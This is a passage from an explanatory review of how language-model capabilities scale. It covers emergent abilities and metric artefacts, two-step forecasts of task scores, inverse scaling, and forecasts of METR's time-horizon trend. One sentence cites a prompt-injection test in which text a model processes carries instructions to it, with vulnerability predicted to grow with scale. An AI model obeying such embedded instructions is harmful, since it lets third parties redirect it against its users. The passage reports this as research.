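Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. Larger networks reproduced small photographs with steadily less error, but when the researchers counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps in recognising handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

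These experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump, but not that it created every published jump. The paper says that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, where he said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

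### What partial credit leaves unexplained

For many purposes, users need the whole answer to be right. An accountant adding 4,127 and 2,386 needs 6,513 and could use neither 6,514 nor 1,513. Each of those answers has one wrong digit, so counting wrong digits gives them the same score, although one is off by 1 and the other by 5,000. Schaeffer and his co-authors accept that the best score depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgements of quality also have thresholds.

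Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism in 2022, when they warned that exact match could disguise steady gains. They found that the loss on the correct answers improved for six BIG-Bench tasks even while the usual scores stayed flat. But performance on three tasks still jumped when they used scores that give partial credit for matching words. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of these scores also change abruptly. BLEU, for example, gives zero to an answer that shares no run of four words with the reference answer, even if most of its words are right.

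Loss on the correct answer can also mislead, because it can improve before accuracy does. On the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, Wei and colleagues found that loss fell on the right and wrong options together in the smaller models. The two losses diverged only in larger models, when accuracy rose.

By the formula above, raising the arithmetic score from 8% to 80% requires the loss on the sums to fall by a factor of about 11, however long the answers are. The 2020 scaling law predicts that the same increase in model size would lower the loss on ordinary text by only about 18%. The choice of score may explain why the curve looks abrupt, but it doesn't explain why addition improved so much faster than text prediction in general.

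The GPT-3 study also found smooth improvement by rescoring models that already existed, not by forecasting the scores of new ones. Predicting a larger model's exact-match score requires extending the curve for *p* and then raising the result to a power, which magnifies any error. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.95, the forecast for ten tokens ranges from 39% to 60%.

Results on Word in Context, which tests whether models can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how hard it was at the time to interpret a flat curve. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had proposed.

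### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, changed the horizontal axis from compute to training loss, instead of changing the score on the vertical axis. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. For each set, the three models' scores fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against loss, but usually not when plotted against compute.

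On eight sets, scores improved from the start. The other four were exams and mathematical word problems in both languages, and scores on them stayed at the level of guessing until training loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exams by the probability of the correct answer and by the Brier score, and concluded that the threshold remained.

The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that the models weren't getting better at answering the questions. Suppose the right answer is equally often A, B, C or D. A model that always gives A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model uses the question. Du and colleagues suspect that the smooth LaMDA curves have the same problem, because by their reading only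 the largest model beat the score for uniform guessing. They had to infer how the earlier team had scaled the numbers, so this conclusion is less certain than their own results.

Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually as loss fell, so the curve bends there rather than jumping. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the study's text and its way of splitting that text into tokens, so another developer can't use it as a warning level.

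A threshold in loss helps explain why the model size at which an ability appears varies. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat guessing while two larger models, LaMDA and GPT-3, did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

### How sudden depends on both axes

To say that an ability is present in large models but not in small ones, we only need to rank the scores and the model sizes. Calling the ability's appearance sudden compares a gain in score with an increase in scale, so that claim depends on the intervals on both axes. GPT-3's addition scores show how much the horizontal axis, which measures scale, matters. All versions of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size.

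| Increase in parameters | Gain in score | Points per extra billion parameters | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 to 13 billion | 7 to 8 points | about 0.7 | about 3 |
| 13 to 175 billion | 72 points | 0.4 | 19 |

Progress slows down when plotted against compute or parameter count on a linear axis, and speeds up on a logarithmic one. Published graphs of emergence generally use the logarithmic axis. This suits forecasts over time if developers multiply their compute by a similar factor each year, because equal steps in log compute then take equal time. The linear axis is more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for another billion parameters.

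Under the exact-match formula, if loss falls as a power law, a longer answer shifts the curve on a logarithmic axis toward larger models without making it steeper. In the illustrative table, going from one token to ten shifts it by a factor of about 2,000 in model size. The curve for long answers looks more abrupt because the models tested include more of its flat beginning. The curve is steepest at a score of 37% on the logarithmic axis, but at about 1% on a linear axis, so there the score rises more and more slowly for nearly all of the visible climb.

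Under the formula, replacing exact match with *p* is a monotone transformation, so it keeps the models in the same order and adds no information. But replacing right-or-wrong marks with a model's probabilities adds information, because two models with identical marks can have different probabilities. A monotone transformation cannot refute a claim that scores stay at exactly the level of guessing and then rise. Researchers would need more test questions or a more informative score to do that.

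### Random starts and jumps inside training

Most graphs of emergence show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

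Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and the share of successes rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% as models grow. The average score rises steadily from 9% to 81%, but a developer with one run per size may see a jump from 0% to 90%. Zhao and colleagues found both sudden and gradual trends among their runs. The runs still fell into two groups when scored on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so exact-match scoring had not created the split.

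They also found two groups of runs when they reset the final layers of a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times and retrained it on news and exam questions. The runs that failed did so because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, so the failures are weak evidence about the model's knowledge. A version three times as large learned the format consistently.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for jumps within single training runs. It used models with 14 to 410 million parameters and simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at different times in different runs, but on average it came earlier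 in larger models.

The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the gain. This is stronger evidence of a real change than the shape of a curve, and it contradicts the assumption that *p* always rises smoothly. Most of the tests used a single prompt each. Baherwani and colleagues report that the findings also hold with several prompts, though the timing of the jump varies slightly. A benchmark averages over many kinds of question, so its score could still rise gradually if models learn to handle them at widely different times.

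Researchers now widely accept that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden, and Wei cites several supporting results in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Researchers still disagree about how many jumps this scoring explains, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes the suddenness as contested. Extra training on a task can also bring out abilities that a smaller model seemed to lack, a complication that *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) takes from earlier work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a claimed jump with continuous scores, different prompts, and separate results for easy and hard questions. It also recommends looking for changes inside the model that come before the jump.

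## Predicting task scores from training compute

Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model wants to know how it will score on downstream tasks, such as coding problems or science questions. To forecast those scores, developers usually train a set of small models and fit two curves to the results. The first, a power law, predicts loss from compute, and the second, usually logistic, predicts task score from loss. They then put the large model's planned compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), for example, uses this method to compare collections of training text without training a full-sized model on each.

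Versions of the method differ in which loss joins the two steps. For Llama 3, Meta used the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's own questions. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) instead uses the loss L on a general collection of web pages, and forecasts the average error rate over many tasks:

$$\text{Err} = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ determine how fast the error rate falls as the loss decreases.

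### How a 1% error grows

Suppose that guessing scores 25% on a four-option exam, and that the second step gives

$$\text{score} = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{16(L - 2)}}$$

The steepness of 16 is roughly what the losses and MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla imply, if the difference in loss alone explains the difference in scores. The table shows the effect of the model's loss being 1% lower than forecast.

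| Forecast loss | Forecast score | Score if the loss is 1% lower | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 25.6% | 25.9% | 0.3 points |
| 2.00 | 62.5% | 68.4% | 5.9 points |
| 1.80 | 97.1% | 97.8% | 0.7 points |

In the middle row, a 1% error in loss becomes an error of almost 6 points. Lowering the loss by 1%, from 2.00 to 1.98, takes nearly twice the compute under the refitted Chinchilla formula.

Forecasts of loss can be off by less than 1%. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle collisions and tested it on five larger ones, trained with up to 113 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The average error was 0.26% and the worst was 0.66%. In the middle of the exam's curve, errors of that size would shift the predicted score by about 1.6 and 4 points.

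The second step can go wrong even if the loss forecast is perfect. If all the small models have losses of 2.2 or more, the formula puts their scores between 25% and 28%. A different curve, with a steepness of 20 and a midpoint of 2.05, gives scores that differ by less than a point over that range. On a 1,000-question exam, chance alone typically moves a score by 1.4 points, more than the gap between the curves. But at a loss of 2.00, the second curve forecasts 80% instead of 62.5%.

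### The GPT-4 coding forecast

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind while it was training GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) first describes a forecast of the final loss on the company's own code, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It was very accurate. OpenAI then forecast results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI skipped the loss step and fitted

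$$-\,\text{mean}(\log \text{pass rate}) = \frac{\alpha}{C^{k}}$$

where C is training compute and α and k are constants.

Averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean, which can differ greatly from the pass rate that people usually quote.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 81% | 41% | 9% |
| Model B | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

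A perfect forecast of the geometric mean therefore does not determine whether the model will solve 9% or 41% of problems on an average attempt. But the logarithm is more sensitive than the ordinary average to progress at low pass rates. If a model goes from solving a problem once in 10,000 attempts to once in 100, its average pass rate hardly changes, while the logarithm moves halfway to a perfect score.

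The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solves would make the average minus infinity too. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once, given many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI doesn't give numerical errors or a forecast for GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%.

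OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished, so they were a real test. But it had chosen both the score and the problems so that a power law could predict the results. Grouping the problems made the score easier to interpret, because when pass rates within a group are similar, the geometric mean is close to the arithmetic mean. Leaving out the hardest problems was a more serious limitation, because an ability that small models lack would first show on those problems. OpenAI expected the same law to hold for every problem in the set, but its method could not test this on problems that the small models never solved.

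### Probability on the wrong answers

Scores on multiple-choice questions ought to be easier to forecast than scores on coding tasks, because even a small model assigns some probability to the right answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines where predictability disappears. Using five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, and 12 benchmarks, it measures how closely a model's score on each question followed its training compute.

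On the ARC Challenge science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That probability is measured against everything the model might write next. Dividing it by the total probability of the listed options reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to 40%. Marking answers as right or wrong reduced it further. The Brier score, which had smoothed some apparent jumps in earlier work, did not restore the lost correlation.

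A model's mark on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer 40% gets the mark if three wrong options have 20% each, but loses it if one of them has 60%. Larger models tend to give more probability to wrong options as well as right ones, presumably because they give less to words that aren't options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer 0.1% and each wrong option 0.05%, while a larger model gives the right answer 1% and one wrong option 2%. The larger model's loss on the right answer is 2.3 nats lower, but only the small model gets the question right.

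Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fluctuations in the probability a model gives to wrong options don't cancel out over a benchmark, and suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question. They leave open whether these trends can be extrapolated, because the probabilities of wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude even when the probability of the right answer was the same.

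### How often the forecasts work

Task scores often fail to follow a predictable trend, at least in one much-used set of results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They called a task predictable if its scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy, or stayed flat and then climbed.

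The 39% comes from 46 tasks in one study, so it is not a general success rate for two-step forecasts. The last kind of failure also includes tasks that follow an S-shaped curve, which a logistic second step is meant to handle. These curves are still hard to extend from their flat beginnings, as in the exam example. The original study had forecast an average over tasks, which can be regular even when many of the individual tasks are not.

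Lourie and colleagues also found that the relation between loss and task score depends on the text used to measure loss. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, another collection. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Measuring loss on computer code instead left the task scores unchanged but made the C4 models appear much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the same switch reversed which group appeared better.

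A forecast can also fail because of details of the experiment, even if the task itself scales regularly. Two research teams both used ten of the tasks and found clearly different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, one team's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve, but the teams offered different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, one team's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

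Loss corresponds to capability more reliably when models train on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that this correspondence holds even when developers change the model's size, its design or how it splits text into tokens. This helps a developer planning a larger version of an existing model, but not an outsider comparing models from companies that train on different text.

### Tasks that got worse, then better

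Forecasts that assume steady improvement fail on some tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested even larger models on 11 of these tasks, and on six, performance fell and then recovered as model size increased. GPT-4 later reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out.

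A likely cause is a distractor, meaning an easier task that resembles the real one. Small models can do neither task. Medium-sized models learn the easier one and so give confident wrong answers, while large models can tell the two apart. A forecaster with results from only small and medium-sized models would wrongly predict that scores would keep falling.

Adding a single worked example to the prompt also changed the results. On the tasks where performance had still been getting worse with size, the trend became U-shaped or flat, so part of the apparent decline was specific to one way of prompting. Performance can also improve with size and then get worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports this pattern on a test of prompt injection, in which text that a model should merely process contains instructions to it. It predicts that vulnerability to this kind of attack will keep growing with scale.

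### Curves with more bends

One repair keeps the scores and changes the formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly. With one bend, the formula is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

where y is the score or error and x is compute, model size or the amount of data. The bend is at d, f sets how sharp it is, and c₁ sets how much the slope changes. The curve can even turn around, so it can describe a U shape. Each further bend adds another three numbers to estimate. A curve with no bends has three, and a curve with three bends has 12.

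The formula extrapolated better than four simpler ones on 15 of 20 language data sets. Ten of the 20 recorded task scores instead of losses, and the formula extrapolated best on seven of those. On one of the other three, a unit-conversion task with one worked example, its error was about seven times that of a simpler formula.

Caballero and colleagues also show where the method stops working. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, with more than 1,000 runs for each size of training set. The curve bends sharply at about 415 training examples, but they needed results up to at least 720 examples to extrapolate it. Even when they simulated the curve without noise, they needed points up to 415. If a bend is sharp enough, researchers can't predict it from the results before it, however many runs they average.

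### What extra parameters cost

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared simple and complicated formulas on the same models. Working at Apple, they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted each formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and forecast scores on 12 benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their own formula goes straight from compute to score:

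$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. The formula has only two numbers to fit and gives the same S-shaped curve as the exact-match scores in the earlier ten-token example. OpenAI's coding formula has the same form, but it averages the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems. Krajewski's team take the logarithm of the average score, so they can include problems that no small model solves.

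| Formula | Numbers to fit | Variation explained in the fitted runs | Average error on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 2 | 98.6% | 1.5 points |
| Direct, with one bend | 6 | 99.3% | 2.0 points |
| Two-step, straight line from loss to score | 2, plus the loss law | 94.3% | 4.4 points |
| Two-step, logistic from loss to score | 4, plus the loss law | 97.4% | 4.7 points |

In both pairs, the formula with more parameters fits the old runs better but predicts the new ones worse. Four extra parameters raise the direct forecast's average error by half a point, and two extra raise the two-step forecast's by 0.3 points. In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the direct formulas with and without a bend were each more accurate on six benchmarks, but the one with a bend had larger errors where it did worse. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, it missed by 5.6 points,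 while the plain power law missed by 1.9.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to mistakes in the predicted loss that grow in the second step. They also say that two-step curves often fit the old runs better than direct ones, but on average in their own results, the direct curves fit better. Part of the problem may therefore be that the two-step curves had the wrong shape.

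The direct formula works only where small models have already begun to succeed. Runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing were dropped, and forecasts became reliable only beyond an amount of compute that differed from task to task. The training text also matters, because models trained only on C4 stayed at the level of guessing in code and mathematics, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

### Borrowing other developers' models

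Most researchers can't afford to train dozens of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use public ones instead. Families of models, such as Meta's Llama 2 in its various sizes, differ in how much they gain from the same compute, so a single curve from compute to score fits them badly. The proposed law puts a short list of capabilities, S, between the two:

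$$S = \theta_f \ln C + \nu_f$$

$$\ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} = \beta \cdot S + \alpha$$

The constants θ and ν are specific to the model family *f* and describe how efficiently the family turns compute into capability. The constants β and α are specific to the task and are the same for every family.

The capabilities come from principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted averages that best summarise many scores. Across 77 models from 21 families, one average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and three together accounted for about 97%. The result resembles Epoch's index, but with three abilities instead of one.

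They then fitted the law to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and forecast the scores of 30 models trained with more. The tasks included word puzzles and questions in Persian, on which earlier work had reported sudden jumps. The scores followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the forecasts were much more accurate than those from compute alone. For arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter and removing a mathematics benchmark from the inputs. They published their formulas in May 2024 and report that the forecasts held up for 20 models released later, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

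Forecasting from three capabilities takes three weights and a constant for each task, compared with a slope and a constant for compute alone. The extra weights improved the forecasts, and Ruan and colleagues found that using three capabilities worked best in most of their experiments. Each extra weight uses new information about the models, whereas adding a bend to the curve only lets it fit the same data more flexibly. The forecasts for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are weaker evidence. They predicted GPT-4's results accurately from weaker models, but were tested only on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one agent benchmark and only on GPT-4 for the other.

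The method requires a model's scores on the simpler benchmarks. If the model doesn't exist yet, a forecaster first has to predict its capabilities from compute, using only data from the model's own family. This brings back a two-step forecast, with errors from both steps. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) also argues that mixing families makes predictions less accurate for a developer planning one particular family.

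### How close forecasts come

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast how scores will develop during a training run, instead of using a fixed formula. It does not use the average loss, because averaging hides which tokens a model is getting better at predicting. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 for logistic scaling laws. It correctly ranked competing ways of training a model by their final scores 77% of the time, compared with about 64% for the logistic laws.

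An average error of 2 points is good enough for many planning decisions, but errors on individual tests can be larger, either in points or relative to the score. Apple's direct power law was off by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On LBPP, a coding test with low scores, its error of 1.5 points was 13% of the score. Both predictions stayed within 6.7 times the compute of the fitted runs, whereas OpenAI's coding forecast spanned a factor of 1,000. An average error of 2 points over the shorter range may not stay small over the longer one.

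Like the loss formulas, these methods mostly leave out reinforcement learning and other post-training, which can raise a model's scores substantially without changing the pretraining compute on the horizontal axis. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore forecasts the best score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, instead of the average score. A particular model may score well below that limit, and better post-training methods can raise the limit.

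## Forecasts of the time horizon and the choice of curve

Forecasts of METR's time horizon usually ignore training compute and rely on release dates. METR takes the models that set a new record, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon *h* against its release date *d*, and fits a straight line:

$$\ln h = a + b\,d$$

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by *b*. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days from models going back to GPT-2 in 2019. Extending their line gave a one-month horizon, which METR counts as 167 working hours, by about 2030.

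### One record and four doubling times

METR has since published three more doubling times. The last column of the table shows the time horizon each trend would give after a year, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | 12 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (the 2025 paper) | 207 days | 41 hours |
| From 2019 (January 2026) | 196 days | 44 hours |
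| From 2023 (January 2026) | 131 days | 83 hours |
| From 2024 (January 2026) | 89 days | 206 hours |

The first row gives about one working week and the last about five working weeks. Starting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the slowest trend would reach the one-month horizon in spring 2028 and the fastest in January 2027.

The four figures differ for several reasons. METR (2026) found that the old and new task suites give the same doubling time, 196 days, over the whole period, so the drop from 207 presumably comes from adding newer models. Both trend lines use the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which have no new ones. From 2023 onwards, the new suite shows progress about 20% faster than the old one, because early versions of GPT-4 scored lower on it and GPT-5 scored 55% higher. This difference comes from revising the measure. Moving the start date from 2019 to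 2024 revises the forecasting model without changing any AI model's score, and it is justified only if the speed-up of 2024 was real.

METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting procedure made little difference to the trend. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's later results file, shows a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

Errors in the human times also matter less for the trend than for the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty in tasks that few or no people completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.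 That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by about eight months on the slowest trend and three and a half months on the fastest. The doubling time itself could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### Results above the first line

When the 2025 paper came out, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, about 50 minutes. If the record doubled every 207 days, it would have reached a little under 3 hours a year later, but Opus 4.6 scored more than four times that.

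Even forecasters who allowed for a faster trend underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, when the record was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her estimate because recent progress might have been faster. METR's 131-day trend, published two weeks later, would have given about 40 hours, the top of her range, and the 89-day trend about 110.

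Seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Opus 4.6 had already reached half of her median. She did not take METR's 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded more cautiously in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact, because Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of what it could not do.

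### Four curves through the same results

The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data from February 2026 tried four curves for how ability rises with release date. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line gives METR's exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic makes the horizon grow faster than exponentially. A power law allows either, but the fitted curve was faster than exponential. The fourth curve levels off.

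All four curves fitted about equally well. The summed log probabilities they assigned to results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points over the whole data set. The average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual outcome was 0.067 for every curve. One of the METR paper's main authors objected that the data start in 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the early models badly. When the analyst added those models, the gap in summed log probability between the best and worst curves shrank to about 3 points.

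These scores are a weak test of the curves, though. The reanalysis lets each AI model's ability lie above or below the trend, so almost any trend can reproduce the model's passes and failures. A stronger test would be to fit the curves to models released before some date and predict how later models perform.

The curves differ far more in their forecasts than in their scores. The levelling curve almost never reaches a one-month horizon. An equal mix of the quadratic and the power law reaches a horizon of 125 years of work at an 80% success rate in about April 2031 on average, and the straight line reaches it about 1.7 years later.

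Results since then haven't settled the matter. The last model in the data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, with a horizon of about 6 hours. The next records, about 12 hours in February and at least 16 in the spring, are on or above a trend that doubles every four months. But they are far below one month, so they don't rule out a curve that levels off below that.

### An S-curve in hours

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR dismissed a plateau too quickly. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow, was 6 June 2025.

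They also built a second model, in which the horizon is a product of two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1\,B(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\,R(d)\bigr)$$

B is the base model's ability, and R is what reasoning adds, which is zero for models that don't reason. Each follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points at 21 November 2024 for B and 6 June 2026 for R. On this account, base models improved more slowly once scaling them became too expensive, but the arrival of reasoning hid the slowdown. Growth would then level off unless there were another breakthrough of similar size.

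The paper compares the curves by mean squared error. Taking the square root gives a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-shaped | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

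Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair. Their curves have more parameters, they tested the curves on the same models used to fit them, and each method minimised a different error. The choice of error matters a great deal. When errors are measured in minutes and squared, missing a 3-hour horizon by 10% adds 324 to the total, while missing a 30-second horizon by 10% adds almost nothing. METR's line minimises errors in log hours, which count the two misses equally. Only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise the error shown in the table, which gave it an advantage.

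The inflection point also depends on the scale. An S-curve in hours has no inflection point when plotted in log hours, because its growth rate falls from the beginning. A claim that the inflection point has passed therefore applies only to hours, not to ability.

Both fitted curves have turned out too low. The single logistic curve has its inflection point around June 2025, and a logistic curve is at half its ceiling there. The best models at the time were OpenAI's o3, at 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, at 110, so the ceiling is roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had scored 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite before the paper appeared. The two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when the exponential reaches about 6 hours, and then levels off. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, starts at 8.5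 hours.

None of this shows that growth will stay exponential. Ge and colleagues presented a plateau only as a plausible alternative. METR cautions against trusting any S-curve fitted before growth has visibly slowed, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

### The case for super-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. The main argument is that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do whatever people can do, should be able to finish a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such a system arrives, growth must become faster than exponential before then.

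A simple version of the idea makes each doubling of the horizon take a fixed multiple *r* of the time the previous one took. If the first takes a time T, then *n* doublings take

$$T\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

With *r* below 1, this total never exceeds T/(1 − *r*), however many doublings there are. The table starts from 12 hours and a first doubling of 131 days, and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours. The longer threshold, 125 years, is for an "automated coder", an AI system that could replace a company's programmers. The February reanalysis takes this threshold from the AI Futures Project.

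| Each doubling takes | Years until a horizon of 1 year | Years until a horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| the same time | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10% less than the last | 1.9 | 2.8 |

In the bottom row, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.6 years. Raising the required horizon from 1 year to 125 delays the date by less than a year there, compared with two and a half years for steady doublings and almost seven for lengthening ones. One of the METR paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, accepted the argument about infinity but noted that there is little data on how sharply the curve bends. He wrote that the parameter controlling this in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

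The argument from infinity does not help much in forecasting dates. It assumes that AGI will arrive, which is much of what the forecast is supposed to establish, and it is consistent with the bend coming next year or in 2045. It's also doubtful that matching people requires an infinite horizon on METR's scale, because the same formula gave METR's contractors a horizon of only 1.5 hours.

Early results also went against the version in *AI 2027*. METR found that an exponential fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's new 80% horizon for GPT-5 was 25 minutes. A reader replied that the super-exponential line in *AI 2027* showed 4 hours by the end of the year. The best model released by the end of 2025, GPT-5.2, had an 80% horizon of about 55 minutes. That is good evidence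 against that line, though a curve that bends upward later would still be consistent with the result.

Signs that AI is speeding up its own development would be better evidence for super-exponential growth. METR looked for such signs at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. If the log of the time horizon keeps rising linearly with capability, doubling the pace of progress would halve the horizon's doubling time.

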